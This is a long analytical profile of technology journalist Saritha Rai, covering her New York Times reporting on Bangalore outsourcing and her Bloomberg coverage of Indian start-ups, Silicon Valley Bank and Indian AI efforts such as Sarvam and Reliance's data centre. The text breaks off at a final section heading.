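# Saritha Rai's career in technology journalism

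## Her career and her New York Times reporting from Bangalore

Saritha Rai is an Indian journalist who writes about technology and business. In the 2000s she reported for the New York Times from Bangalore, the southern Indian city where much of the country's software and call-centre industry had grown up. She later covered Indian technology companies for Bloomberg, which made her its Asia artificial intelligence reporter in September 2023.

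Rai has degrees from Bangalore University and Stanford University. The public record of her earlier career is little more than a list of employers. Ahmed (2023), in *Bloomberg appoints Rai its Asia AI reporter*, a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, wrote that she had been a technology correspondent for Time magazine, a business and technology writer and columnist for the New York Times, a columnist for CBS Interactive, a contributor to the Indian Express and Forbes, and a contributing editor for Forbes Asia. Ahmed gave no dates for these jobs, and the list may not be chronological. Rai's own articles show that she was reporting for the New York Times from Bangalore in February 2004 and December 2005.

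Rai's current work location is uncertain. Her entry in Prowly's commercial directory of journalists lists the United States, but her Bluesky profile gives her job title and no location, so it doesn't confirm this.

### Why Bangalore was news in America

Outsourcing is paying an outside firm, often in another country, to do work that a company once did in-house. Manufacturers had long outsourced factory work, and by the early 2000s good communication links let companies outsource office work too, such as answering customers' calls, handling insurance inquiries, and writing software. Graduates who had thought their jobs safe were now also at risk. By 2004 outsourcing had become an issue in the presidential campaign. The Washington Times (2004) reported that John Kerry was arguing that George W. Bush's administration had done too little to stop the loss of American jobs to India.

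In *Bangalore glitter*, an article for the International Herald Tribune, Rai reported that some Americans used "Bangalored" to mean having lost one's job to an offshore contractor. *Bangalore Beats Silicon Valley* (2004), an anonymous post on the technology forum Slashdot that January, gave a figure of 150,000 engineers in the city, about 20,000 more than in the San Francisco Bay Area, and drew 779 comments. Lower pay attracted employers to Bangalore. Rai wrote that even after recent double-digit raises, a qualified professional there cost about a quarter of what a peer earned in the Bay Area.

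### The people who took the calls

In *U.S. Payrolls Change Lives in Bangalore*, Rai (2004) argued that a "social revolution" was under way among call-centre workers barely in their twenties. Her main example was Roopa Murthy, 24, who had an accounting degree from a women's college, had moved from Mysore in 2002, and worked for 24/7 Customer, a back-office company with some 3,000 employees. Murthy earned $400 a month, several times her father's salary when he retired after decades in government service, and sent part of it home. She called herself Dana Scully to callers, after the character in "The X-Files", and had cut her hair to match. She had owned one pair of sandals through college and now had Nike and Adidas sneakers, imported cosmetics, a cellphone and a credit card. She drank dry martinis at a Bangalore pub, whereas her curfew in Mysore had never been later than nine in the evening.

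Rai also reported reasons for the change. Most employees worked at night to match daytime in America, which cut them off from friends and family. Some were living away from their parents for the first time. Prakash Gurbuxani, chief executive of a call centre with 1,000 employees, thought loneliness drove them into relationships, which then worried them because their parents were so controlling. At another firm, ICICI OneSource, new recruits asked a counsellor what flirting was. The work also exposed employees to things they could not have. They dealt with car insurance though they might never own a car, and booked hotel suites that cost nearly as much as their annual pay. Murthy, who had no passport, envied her callers' all-night shops and reliable electricity.

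It is unclear how much of a revolution this was. Rai wrote that the new jobs were shaking caste, religion and other old divisions, but nobody she quoted mentioned caste, and the one case involving religion is at least half a counterexample. Binitha Venugopal, a Hindu with a Christian boyfriend, had left her call-centre job for daytime work to please her parents. She would not marry him without their approval, but she would not accept a husband they chose either. The number of jobs was also modest by Indian standards. About 150,000 had been created in two years, enough for about one in twenty of the three million English-speaking graduates India produced over that period at the rate Rai gave. The article does show in close detail what $400 a month could buy a young woman from Mysore, and how much of her new life she preferred not to discuss at home.

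### Masses for overseas Catholics

In June 2004 the New York Times published Rai's *Short on Priests, U.S. Catholics Outsource Prayers to Indian Clergy*, which described how American, Canadian and European churches with too few priests sent Mass intentions to India, especially to Kerala, a south-western state with a large Christian population. A Mass intention is a request that a priest say Mass for a particular purpose, often for the soul of a dead relative, and it usually comes with an offering of money.

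Most of the requests came through the Vatican, bishops or religious bodies, by post or with visiting clergymen, though a significant number came by e-mail. A priest in Kerala announced the intention and said the Mass in Malayalam, the local language. Bishop Sebastian Adayanthrath, auxiliary bishop of the Ernakulam-Angamaly diocese in Cochin, said his diocese received an average of 350 requests a month from overseas. Most went to needy priests. A request from the United States typically came with $5, while local residents gave 40 rupees, or 90 cents. The priests earned $45 a month.

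By these figures, the trade was small and hardly mattered to the Indian economy, though the money could matter a great deal to an individual priest. One American offering equalled a ninth of a priest's monthly pay. If every overseas request brought $5, the diocese took in $1,750 a month, enough to pay about 39 priests. Church officials told The Washington Times that a priest could say only one Mass a day, a rule meant to stop anyone hoarding requests, so 350 requests a month would occupy about a dozen priests.

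Several people Rai interviewed for the article objected to the comparison in its headline. Congregations in Kerala told her the practice was several decades old. The Rev. Vincent Kundukulam, of a seminary near Cochin, said the church was "not a business enterprise" and that it was "sad and pathetic" to connect the custom with sending software work to places with cheaper labour. Adayanthrath saw it as a way for rich churches short of priests to support smaller churches in poorer countries. The Rev. Paul Thelakkat, a spokesman for the synod of the Syro-Malabar Church, insisted that every prayer received the same treatment whether the money came in dollars, euros or rupees.

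The Washington Times had made the same comparison from Cochin eleven weeks before Rai, citing a racing fan who had a thanksgiving Mass said in Kerala for Michael Schumacher's victory in the Australian Grand Prix. Two days before Rai's article appeared, the US government-funded broadcaster Voice of America repeated the Schumacher story in *Catholic Priests in India 'Outsourced' to Meet Clergy Shortage in West* (2004). Thelakkat told both outlets that an old custom had become news because of the quarrel over corporate outsourcing.

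Still, several other writers repeated Rai's version. Montages' *Outsourcing Prayers* (2004), a blog post, quoted it at length, with her byline, on the day of publication. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Markets in everything* reproduced the prices and cited Thelakkat's remark about dollars and rupees as an example of "unit of account equivalence". Christian Today's *Recent outsourcing of technological jobs to India extended to Prayers* retold the story for religious readers, and a columnist in The Providence Phoenix joked about it. All four credited the New York Times. The Irish Times printed similar figures but credited the Asian Age, an Indian newspaper, so the original source of a retelling is not always clear.

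Eight days after Rai's article, The Tribune's *Religious outsourcing goes to the heavens* (2004) called the business "religious process outsourcing" and added Hindu temples and Sikh gurdwaras to the suppliers. Hinduism Today called one such account misleading. It pointed out that Hindus and Sikhs had long arranged worship at distant temples, and that this had nothing to do with a shortage of priests at home.

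The outsourcing framing correctly describes why requests for Masses went from the West to Kerala: the West lacked priests, Kerala had them, and a few dollars went further there. But it fails as economics, because a company outsources to pay less for the same work, whereas an overseas request brought more than five times the local rate, and no American priest lost his living. Nair's *Outsourcing Prayers* (2004) put the price of a Mass in Kerala at as little as a sixtieth of the Western price, which would mean that sending requests there did save money. At $5 a request, however, that implies a Western Mass cost $300. This is hard to reconcile with what James Narithookil, rector of a college in Bangalore, told Rai, which was that the American requests he distributed among his 50 priests came with $5 to $10.

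The outsourcing comparison fits best on the difficulty of checking the work, the point the church's defenders would have liked least. Customers who send work abroad have trouble checking it, and critics told The Washington Times that nobody could verify whether a priest had actually said the Mass. One of them, Joseph Pulikunnel of the Indian Institute of Christian Studies, attributed the whole practice to the "lure of money". A priest with a $5 intention for every day of the month would have had $150 on top of his $45. The worry about incentives is fair, but an exchange of offerings within one church is not a contract with an outside firm. Kundukulam was right on the main point, and Rai's phrase "a sacred if unusual version of outsourcing" reflects the headlines of an election year.

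The shortage of priests continued. By December 2008, at least 800 Indian priests were working in the United States and foreign bishops were travelling to Kerala to look for more, according to Hinduism Today's (2008) summary of a later New York Times report.

### Returnees and start-ups

In *Indians Find They Can Go Home Again*, Rai (2005) described technology professionals moving back to India from the United States, which she called a reverse brain drain. She opened on a street in Palm Meadows, a gated community in the Bangalore suburb of Whitefield. Ajay Kela, 48, president of the outsourcing firm Symphony Services, had moved there from California the year before. His neighbours included the head of Cisco Systems in India, an executive of the outsourcing firm Infosys and a man who had left Cupertino to run a start-up, all of whom had returned from the United States. Home prices in Palm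 Meadows had tripled in a year, and rents had quadrupled. Nasscom, the trade group of Indian outsourcing companies, estimated that 30,000 technology professionals had moved back to India in 18 months.

Rai attributed Indians' return from America partly to pay. Senior managers in India earned almost as much as those in the West, and packages of half a million dollars a year were common in Bangalore. The gap for new engineers was as wide as ever, with starting salaries of about $12,000 in India against $60,000 in Silicon Valley. Senior managers could therefore return with little loss of pay, and their employers could still hire cheap engineers to work under them. Many returnees also wanted to raise their children in Indian culture or look after ageing parents. Kela, who had once gone to job fairs in California to persuade Indians to return, now received ten résumés a month from people with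 decades of experience in America. Brink Lindsey of the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, told Rai that the United States would miss such people, though he thought their departure might increase trade between the two countries.

The article is better on how the returnees lived than on its thesis. Venki Sundaresan, of Cypress Semiconductor, avoided the gated communities, sent his twin daughters to a neighbourhood school and drove an Indian-made Maruti. "What is the point of dodging around Bangalore's potholes in a limo?" he asked. Parents play a more direct part here than in Murthy's story. Sanjay Swamy, who was trying to build a Silicon Valley-style team at Ketera Technologies, found that prospective fathers-in-law kept telephoning the company to check his employees' ages, titles and salaries. He wrote a memo setting a policy for these calls.

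The size of the trend should be treated with caution, because Nasscom spoke for companies that gained from the impression that talent was flowing to India, and most of the people Rai quoted were executives or recruiters with a similar interest. The newspaper had already covered the subject seventeen months earlier, when Waldman (2004) visited Palm Meadows for *Indians Go Home, but Don't Leave U.S. Behind*. Electrostani's blog post *On High Tech workers returning to India* (2004) said in response that the account rang true but that the phenomenon was probably still small. Nasscom's figure works out at 20,000 returnees a year, while Sengupta (2006), in *Skills Gap Hurts Technology Boom in India*, put India's new engineers at nearly 400,000 a year, or about twenty for each returnee. But Sengupta also reported that a study commissioned by Nasscom had found only one engineering graduate in four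 employable. If that was even roughly right, people with long experience abroad were worth more to employers than their numbers suggest.

Rai also wrote about what the boom had done to the city. In the International Herald Tribune piece, which a local blog reposted in January 2006, she described office towers with Microsoft and Yahoo logos above streets of smoking buses and uncollected garbage. An overpass on the airport road had stood half-built for years. Vijayendra Rao, 24, who had moved from New York to work for the consulting firm Accenture, found it "ludicrous" that a city working around the clock for the rest of the world closed its pubs before midnight. Rangu Salgame, who ran Cisco in South Asia, thought Bangalore appealed to business so strongly that its negatives could be ignored. Rai remarked drily that people like Salgame often seemed to overlook the shortcomings.

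*Is the Next Silicon Valley Taking Root in Bangalore?*, published in March 2006, claimed that Bangalore was moving from cheap services to invention. Rai probably wrote the article, but this is unconfirmed. Shikhin Garg (2008) reposted the text on the website of the investment firm Inventus Capital Partners without crediting Rai or the New York Times. The only evidence that she wrote it is that the Bangalore dateline and the subject fit her beat.

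The article's main example is Read-Ink Technologies, where twenty young engineers were writing software to recognise handwriting. Its founders, Thomas Binford, a retired Stanford computer science professor, and his wife Ione, a former Hewlett-Packard manager, had arrived four years earlier with five suitcases. Products then on sale were 80 to 85 per cent accurate, and Binford promised to improve on that by 5 to 7 per cent. The couple had put their savings and retirement fund into the company and lived on its ground floor. To help cover the costs, Ione Binford ran an all-night outsourcing business in which seven accountants served American customers.

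Other evidence came from investors. Silicon Valley Bank was seeing twice as many Indian start-ups seeking capital as it had a few months before. A business-plan competition with a top prize of $150,000 drew 125 entries. About 40 per cent of the companies in which Norwest Venture Partners had invested, some twenty in all, had development operations in India. This evidence shows interest rather than success, and Read-Ink itself had yet to sign its first business customer.

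The newer firms were also much like the older ones. Open-Silicon, a chip-engineering company, had its chief executive in Bangalore, but its headquarters were in Sunnyvale, California, and most of its customers were within five miles of there. Few investors were willing to back a company at its earliest stage. Sabeer Bhatia, the Hotmail co-founder, who had left Bangalore for California, pointed to the Valley's accessible "entrepreneurial heroes", of whom Bangalore had few. Sridhar Mitta, who headed the local chapter of a network for entrepreneurs, said Bangalore would not be another Valley "anytime soon", though it might compete with Boston or Austin.

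## Covering Indian technology companies for Bloomberg until 2023

Rai was writing for Bloomberg by April 2016. Her published biographies give no starting date, but the news site DealStreetAsia credits her with a Bloomberg article from 11 April that year about a new Indian payment system. Her title before September 2023 was India technology correspondent, according to Ahmed.

Rai's New York Times articles had mostly been about Indians who worked for American companies. At Bloomberg she wrote more about companies that sold things to Indians, and about their foreign investors. In January 2020 she and Archana Chaudhary covered the cold reception India gave Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, when he offered to invest $1 billion there. In April 2021 Rai reported that India had gained six unicorns, private start-ups worth $1 billion or more, in four days. In a story on working from home during the 2020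 lockdown, she described a lawyer in Rajasthan who wore an undershirt because of the heat while seeking bail for a client.

Much of Rai's work was deal reporting, which depends heavily on anonymous sources. She relied on "people familiar with the matter" for a story on 8 December 2022 about the payments company PhonePe's plan to raise up to $1 billion. For another story that day, Bloomberg had a copy of a lawsuit in which BharatPe, also a payments company, sought about $10.7 million from a co-founder and his wife for allegedly misusing its money.

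Readers can sometimes check a prediction from unnamed sources against later events, even though they cannot check the sources themselves. In July 2020 Rai reported that the online insurance seller Policybazaar aimed to go public in 2021 at a valuation above $3.5 billion. Its parent company listed in November 2021, raising $761 million, and its shares rose 23 per cent on the first day.

### The Unified Payments Interface

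Bloomberg published *India's Audacious Plan to Bring Digital Banking to 1.2 Billion People* in April 2016, on the day the Unified Payments Interface (UPI) started. India's retail banks had created the system with the central bank's backing. More than 233 million Indians had never been to a bank, most accounts had a balance of zero, and the country had only about 23 million credit cards. But it had 220 million smartphones, and Aadhaar, a national identity scheme that ties a 12-digit number to a person's fingerprints, irises or face, had just enrolled its billionth person.

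To pay someone through UPI, a user types the recipient's virtual ID, a short address like an e-mail address, into a phone app and enters a PIN. A central switch, run by the non-profit National Payments Corporation of India, finds the bank account behind the ID. The payer's bank checks the PIN and debits the payer's account, then the recipient's bank credits the recipient's account. The two banks settle afterwards. NextBillion's *Unified Payment Interface Will Be the Next Big Thing in Mobile Banking* (2016) put the payment time at a few minutes and the limit at 100,000 rupees, then about $1,500. The payer needs neither the recipient's bank details nor an app from their own bank. Padhi and Parikh explained in *India readies Unified Payment Interface for mobile payments* that this works because the system has a single programming interface, a common set of commands for software.

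Nearly everyone Bloomberg quoted had a stake in the system's success. Vinod Khosla, the billionaire investor, backed a mobile banking start-up through his incubator, Khosla Labs, which Srikanth Nadhamuni ran. Nandan Nilekani had led the push for Aadhaar and was advising banks on the new network. Binny Bansal had co-founded the online retailer Flipkart, which had recently bought PhonePe, then building an app on UPI. The exception was Akanksha Sharma, an analyst at GSMA Intelligence, who said success would depend on the banks, the start-ups, the user experience and digital literacy.

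The article raised the main doubt, which was cost. Fees would have to be very low because the average monthly wage in India was about $300. Nadhamuni expected a "shampoo-sachet revolution", named after the small packets that had brought shampoo to people who could not afford a bottle.

The doubt about cost proved unfounded for consumers. By 2022 UPI was nearly free for them, and the government was paying incentives to promote its use by merchants, according to the IMF's *Digital-Journeys* (2022). The sachet comparison doesn't explain the low cost, since a company can make a profit on sachets. The article also put heavy emphasis on Aadhaar, but a UPI payment needs a PIN rather than a fingerprint, and the identity scheme mattered more for getting people bank accounts. The ambition in the headline has held up well. In 2016 India hoped to repeat the success of M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money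 service with 22 million users. Sen (2025), in *India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) system and its transformative impact*, considered whether other countries could repeat India's success.

### Flipkart under Walmart

Rai (2021) reported in *Walmart's big bet on India's Flipkart pays off after latest funding round* that Flipkart raised $3.6 billion in July 2021 at a valuation of $37.6 billion. The American retailer Walmart, which had bought a majority of the company for $16 billion three years earlier, invested more, as did the sovereign funds of Abu Dhabi, Singapore and Qatar, a Canadian pension fund and the Chinese internet company Tencent. SoftBank, a Japanese investor that had sold its stake to Walmart "at a handsome profit", bought a stake again.

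Most of this came from a company statement, including the article's only quotation, from Flipkart's chief executive, Kalyan Krishnamurthy. Bloomberg credited Edwin Chan with assistance. The original article's web address still contains the words "is said to raise funding at 40 billion value", according to a repost of Bloomberg's *Walmart's Flipkart Raises Funding at $37.6 Billion Valuation* (2021). This suggests that a first version relied on unnamed sources and that Bloomberg corrected the figure when the statement came out. If so, the sources' figure was about 6 per cent too high.

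Walmart's announcement, *Flipkart Raises US$3.6 Billion in Funding* (2021), calls Flipkart "homegrown", though the company has an American majority owner. In her coverage, Rai reserved the word for a rival, Reliance Industries.

Fortune reprinted the story under a headline claiming that Walmart's bet had paid off, while Bloomberg's headline gave only the valuation. Bloomberg's headline was better, because the round set a price on roughly a tenth of the company, and Walmart put money in rather than taking any out. A stock market listing would have been a better test of the bet. Rai wrote that the round could set Flipkart up for a US listing in 2022, but the company did not list that year.

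She also reported, citing unnamed people, that PhonePe could be worth close to $10 billion. Flipkart had bought PhonePe, then a small payments app, by 2016, and Walmart had carved it out of Flipkart before Rai's report. In December 2022, when funding for start-ups was shrinking, Rai again cited unnamed people and put PhonePe's likely valuation at close to $13 billion, about a third of Flipkart's 2021 valuation.

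### Byju's and the missing $250 million

Rai had followed Byju's, an online education company in Bangalore, since at least July 2019, when she profiled its founder, Byju Raveendran, a former teacher who had become a billionaire at 37. By 2022 it was India's most valuable start-up and was trying to expand abroad through acquisitions. That June, Bloomberg reported that Byju's had offered more than $1 billion for 2U, an American education company, even as it put off payments for Aakash Educational Services, an Indian test-preparation business it was taking over.

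A clearer sign of trouble came on 11 July, when Rai and Antony (2022) reported in *Byju's struggles to close $800-mn funding as investors balk amid tech rout* that about $250 million of an $800 million round had not arrived. The completed round would have valued Byju's at $22 billion. A company spokeswoman blamed "macroeconomic reasons", without elaborating, and said that the two investors, Sumeru Ventures and Oxshott, should pay by the end of August. Raveendran himself had put in about $400 million, so by the company's account no more than about $150 million had come from anyone else.

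Rai and her co-author, Anto Antony, attributed the delay mainly to falling global technology valuations. They called Oxshott "little-known" and noted that Sumeru had not answered an e-mail, but did not look further into who the investors were, as the Indian business site The Morning Context did. Its *Oxshott's fake investment in Byju's and a missing Rs 1,200 crore* (2022), published the same day as their story, traced Oxshott's missing money, about $150 million, to an investment announced in September 2021, long before valuations fell. In another story, The Morning Context reported that one of Byju's investors had hired the investigation firm Kroll, which found "serious discrepancies" at Sumeru.

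Byju's replied that 11 of the 13 investors in the round begun in 2021 had paid, according to The News Minute's *BYJU'S says it received funds from 11 out of 13 investors*. That reply supports the earlier date for part of the missing money, so market conditions in mid-2022 are a poor explanation for it. The Morning Context was asking the more useful question, although "fake" is a strong word for an investment that has not arrived.

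The money had still not arrived when Byju's published its overdue accounts, which showed large losses, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Byju's Releases Delayed Audit Report Showing Large Losses in 2021*. Raveendran turned out to have financed his $400 million investment with loans backed by his stake in the company. Rai and Antony had described the investment as a rare case of an Indian founder joining such a late round, which made it seem like a sign of confidence. The loans made it look riskier, because half of the round depended on the value of the shares the round was meant to support.

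Byju's nevertheless kept its $22 billion valuation for a while. It raised another $250 million, sought more at the same valuation and cut 2,500 jobs, according to Outlook Business' *BYJU's In Process To Raise $700 Million At Flat Valuation*. In July 2024 an Indian tribunal opened insolvency proceedings against its parent company.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

The most ambitious of these stories was about Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank where many start-ups kept their money. It had invested heavily in long-term assets that paid little interest, and as interest rates rose, it ran short of cash. On Thursday 9 March 2023 its shares fell 60 per cent while depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and on Friday regulators took it over. Politicians called the episode the first "Twitter-fueled bank run".

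In *Forget the 'Twitter-fueled bank run.'* (2023), Rai, Lizette Chapman, Sarah McBride and Priya Anand argued that the fear had spread in private first. With assistance from Hannah Miller and Tracy Alloway, they reconstructed the week largely from the accounts of named people. Vijay Rayapati, co-founder of the software firm Atomicwork, was at a conference in California when a fellow founder woke him on Wednesday night to ask what he was doing about his money. At 2 a.m. on Thursday, Rayapati warned a WhatsApp group of Indian and Silicon Valley founders that "this might cascade."

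Avinash Raghava, who ran an association of software founders, passed the warning to a group of about 400 people and woke to 265 messages. The warning later reached a forum of 1,500. Rayapati spent Thursday trying unsuccessfully to withdraw his company's money, and on Friday Uber declined his SVB credit card. It is unclear from the article which reporter found which source, but these Indian founders were close to Rai's usual beat.

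The evidence for earlier warnings was thinner, though it included an e-mail that Bloomberg had seen. In that e-mail, sent in November 2022, the investment firm Greenoaks told its companies to be careful about deposits at SVB, according to Bloomberg's *Greenoaks Capital VC Firm Warned Founders About SVB Last Year* (2023). For a similar warning from Jericho Capital, Rai and her colleagues had one unnamed source, and the firm declined to comment.

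Later research supports their order of events. Cookson and Schiller (2023), two of five finance professors who studied the run, found that tweets with the bank's stock ticker rose sharply at about 9 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, and tweets with its name followed about two and a half hours later. Rayapati had already posted his warning at 5 a.m.

The larger claim, that public social media "didn't actually drive" the anxiety, is much weaker. The professors concluded that tweets helped fuel the run, and Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) singled out those from the start-up community. Several events in the Bloomberg story happened after discussion had picked up on Twitter. Gunjit Singh, who made robotic lawn mowers, had heard rumours in January and dismissed them. He tried to move his money only after noon in San Francisco on Thursday, six hours after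 the ticker tweets took off, and the transfer failed. The investment firm Menlo Ventures told its founders late that day to move 30 per cent of their capital. Members of Raghava's WhatsApp group were also sharing tweets, so the private and public channels were hard to separate.

Fortune's headline blamed "a network of wealthy VCs", or venture capitalists, which went further than the reporting. Some investors quietly warned companies, but another founder alerted Rayapati, and founders spread the alarm through the WhatsApp groups. The article is convincing about where the run began but less convincing about what made it so large.

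### The move to artificial intelligence

Rai had already written about Indian companies that used AI, among them Glance, which puts content on phone lock screens, and CropIn, which makes software for farming. In these stories AI was one part of a start-up's business. It was the main subject of *Harvard professor taps A.I. to help teach world's most popular online computer class* (Rai, 2023), published that June. David Malan, who taught Harvard's introductory computing course, CS50, told her that his team was adapting an AI system to mark assignments and testing a virtual teaching assistant that would ask students questions rather than just correct their code. The course had more than 40,000 online students and just over a hundred human assistants.

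Rai relied mostly on Malan's own account of his plans, but also quoted an analyst on the risks to students' privacy. CS50 soon acted on these plans, introducing AI that summer in a class of about 70, according to Inside Higher Ed. In November, Harvard Magazine (2023) described a prototype that answered students' questions at any hour.

When Rai became Asia AI reporter that September, Ahmed said Rai would cover start-ups, innovation, large companies and the regulation of AI in India, China, Japan and South Korea.

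The appointment seems to have started Rai's shift to AI more than it recognised an existing one. On 25 August she was still writing about Zepto, a grocery-delivery start-up whose two 20-year-old founders had raised money at a $1.4 billion valuation. Her story on a tour of India by Jensen Huang, head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia, came out on 21 September, six days before Ahmed's notice, when she may already have known about the new job. After that, most of her stories were about AI, including those on Indian companies. Her geographical range changed at least as much, from mainly one country for seven years or more at Bloomberg to four.

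## Reporting on artificial intelligence in India since 2023

Rai's early stories as an AI reporter were often about Indian start-ups. In November 2023 she profiled the 27-year-old behind Karya, which paid contractors, most of them rural women, up to 20 times the minimum wage to produce data for AI systems. In January 2024 she reported that Krutrim had become India's first AI unicorn, only a month after it announced its first language model. Her later stories dealt more with whether India could supply its own computing power and models.

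### Reliance's data centre

In *Nvidia's Huang teams with Asia's richest man on Blackwell AI hub* (2024), Rai covered a partnership between Nvidia and Mukesh Ambani's conglomerate, Reliance Industries, which would put Nvidia's latest chips, called Blackwell, in a new data centre. Three months later, Bloomberg's *Billionaire Ambani is Building World's Biggest Data Center* (2025), citing unnamed people, put the planned capacity of the site in Jamnagar, Gujarat, at three gigawatts. Rai probably worked on this story too, but that is unconfirmed. Capacity Media's *Ambani's Reliance plan $30bn largest data centre in the world* repeated Bloomberg's cost estimate of $20 billion to $30 billion.

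Gigawatts measure the electricity a data centre can draw, and how much computing it can do with that power depends on the chips. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs roughly 120 kilowatts, so three gigawatts could run well over a million chips, even after allowing for cooling. TechRadar's *India's richest person wants to build the world's largest data center* compared the three-gigawatt plan with a 600-megawatt Microsoft site in Virginia, a fifth of the size, and with India's entire data-centre capacity, then under one gigawatt.

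Ambani himself gave a lower figure, saying Reliance was building infrastructure for one gigawatt, "expandable to multiple gigawatts at one location", according to Entrepreneur India's *Reliance to Build World's Largest Data Centre in Jamnagar* (2025). The firmest commitment since then came in June 2026, when Reliance agreed to build 168 megawatts at Jamnagar for Meta within two years, with an option to expand, as The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) reported. That is less than 6 per cent of three gigawatts. Meta will lease the capacity for its global operations, so a data centre in India does not necessarily give Indian developers more computing power.

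### Microsoft's pledges

In January 2025, Rai reported that Microsoft would invest $3 billion in India over two years. That December, Rai reported that the company had pledged a further $17.5 billion over four years. Both amounts came from Microsoft, and together they show the annual rate of investment nearly tripling, from $1.5 billion to about $4.4 billion.

The $17.5 billion pledge covers 2026 to 2029 and centres on a new cloud region, a group of data centres from which customers rent computing over the internet. It also pays for training workers and for Microsoft's running costs in India, according to HCAMag's *Microsoft announces $17.5 billion investment in India* (2025). Microsoft expected to finish spending the first $3 billion by the end of 2026. It is too early to judge the larger pledge.

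Rai's other stories that season help explain the spending. Foreign companies were giving their products away to attract Indian users, and OpenAI offered a free year of ChatGPT Go. DW noted that in October Google had promised $15 billion over five years. Rai also reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was spending his free time coding an app to analyse cricket.

### Running models on ordinary chips

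In April 2025 Rai wrote about Kompact AI, a system meant to reduce the need for Nvidia's chips. Ziroh Labs, a start-up, had worked on it with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Kompact AI runs AI models on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in everyday computers. Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform thousands of simple calculations at once. *Indian startup unveils system to run AI without advanced chips* describes a demonstration in which the team queried Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on a laptop with an Intel processor.

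Kompact AI is mainly for inference, which means running an already trained model. Training a large model still takes GPUs or similar chips. The article acknowledged that models could already run on CPUs. The free program llama.cpp did this, usually with quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. Mittal, a Ziroh executive, told DigiTimes that Kompact AI did not need quantisation and was four to ten times as fast as llama.cpp.

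That speed would be valuable, but the evidence for it came from Ziroh and its partners. Verdict reported that the institute in Madras, which had helped develop the system, also helped benchmark 17 models on it. Ziroh said Intel and AMD had tested the technology, but Rai's article gave no results. It also left out the sizes of the models run on the laptop, which matter because Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 both come in versions small enough to run on a laptop without Ziroh's system. Rai did make clear which claims were Ziroh's and that William Raduchel, who predicted "a very profound market impact", advised the company.

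Ziroh later made a narrower pitch. Deccan Chronicle's *Ziroh Labs Launches Kompact AI* described a product for business tasks that often need only smaller models, sold in packaged systems for fields such as health care and retail. This is a sensible use for CPUs, but it doesn't ease the shortage of GPUs for training.

### Sarvam and Indian languages

Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up founded in 2023 by Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, launched two models at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. They work by voice and in 22 Indian languages. The larger has 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Sarvam says it trained its models from scratch in India.

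Rai wrote that models from OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, "often struggle with Indian languages". She gave no test results, but there are good reasons to expect this. The web has far more English than Tamil or Odia for a model to learn from. Models also process text in pieces called tokens, which developers choose according to what is common in the training text. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in an Indian script may be split into several. The same sentence then takes more computation and leaves less room for the rest of the conversation. A single Tamil or Malayalam word can also express what takes several words in English, so many word forms are rare. Indians often mix languages, as in Hinglish (Hindi and English), and type them in Latin letters without fixed spellings. Voice systems need recordings of many dialects, which are scarcer than text.

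Foreign companies can work on these problems too, and Raghavan conceded in November 2026 that models had become better in Indian languages. Sarvam's evidence for its lead was limited. An unsigned launch story, which Infinity Compliance reposted as *Sarvam rivals ChatGPT, Claude with AI models customised for India* (2026), reported that Sarvam's vision model scored over 84 per cent on a test of document handling, ahead of much larger rivals. But the figure came from the company, and the test did not measure conversation.

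On 3 April Rai reported that Sarvam was close to raising $300 million to $350 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion to $1.55 billion, up from about $200 million. Her unnamed sources expected the American firm Bessemer Venture Partners to lead the round, with Nvidia and Amazon taking part, according to NDTV's *India AI Startup Sarvam Raises Funds At $1.5 Billion Valuation*. The sources thought the round might close the following week.

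Sarvam did not announce the round until 15 June. Its *Announcing Series B* (2026) gave a valuation of $1.5 billion, with $234 million raised of a planned $300 million. The Indian outsourcing company HCLTech was providing $150 million. Bessemer had invested, but the announcement did not mention Nvidia or Amazon. Rai's sources were right about the valuation but missed HCLTech, the largest investor, though according to Outlook Business, the news site Moneycontrol had reported on 24 March that HCLTech was in talks.

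### The case for sovereign AI

Sovereign AI means models and computing that a country builds or controls itself so that it depends less on foreign companies. Raghavan argued for it in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). When Indians use ChatGPT, he said, their data leaves the country and improves foreign models, which then attract more users. He compared this to colonial India exporting cotton and importing cloth. A foreign supplier can also withdraw its service. In 2025, Rai reported that Anthropic was blocking Chinese-controlled companies from using its models.

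The main argument against India building its own large AI models is cost. Even the most efficient AI systems took tens of billions of dollars to build and operate, according to *Modi's chaotic AI summit showed India's clout and constraints* (2026), a Bloomberg analysis that The News republished without a byline. Big American technology companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than 2,000 times Sarvam's funding round. India's Economic Survey had urged "application-led innovation" instead of a race to build the largest models, according to StratNews Global's *India kicks off global AI summit in New Delhi*. Analysts told Forster and Athar (2026), in *India chases 'DeepSeek moment' with homegrown AI models*, that India was unlikely to match China's success with a cheap, powerful chatbot soon.

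There are also compromises, such as the "sovereign" cloud Microsoft sells to Indian customers and the AI hub Google is building with Indian partners. The German Marshall Fund's *Going Big on Applied AI* called this approach "managed interdependence" and left open whether it delivers real sovereignty.

Raghavan's point about data is weaker than it sounds because it concerns where a model runs more than who trained it. If a foreign developer publishes a model's parameters, an Indian company can run it on servers in India and send no data abroad. Sarvam's Token Factory, which opened in November 2026, offers developers foreign models alongside Sarvam's own and promotes computing on GPUs in India. The risk of losing access is a better reason to train models in India, though doing so does not remove the dependence on Nvidia, whose chips Reliance was buying for Jamnagar.

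The best argument for Sarvam is therefore that it gives India a usable fallback and people who know how to train a large model, neither of which requires matching OpenAI. Raghavan seemed to agree in February, when he said sovereignty mattered "much more in AI than building the biggest models". By November, however, Sarvam was planning a trillion-parameter model for work such as coding and cybersecurity, which he said small models could not do. That would put Sarvam in more direct competition with companies that have far more money.

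### The government's aims

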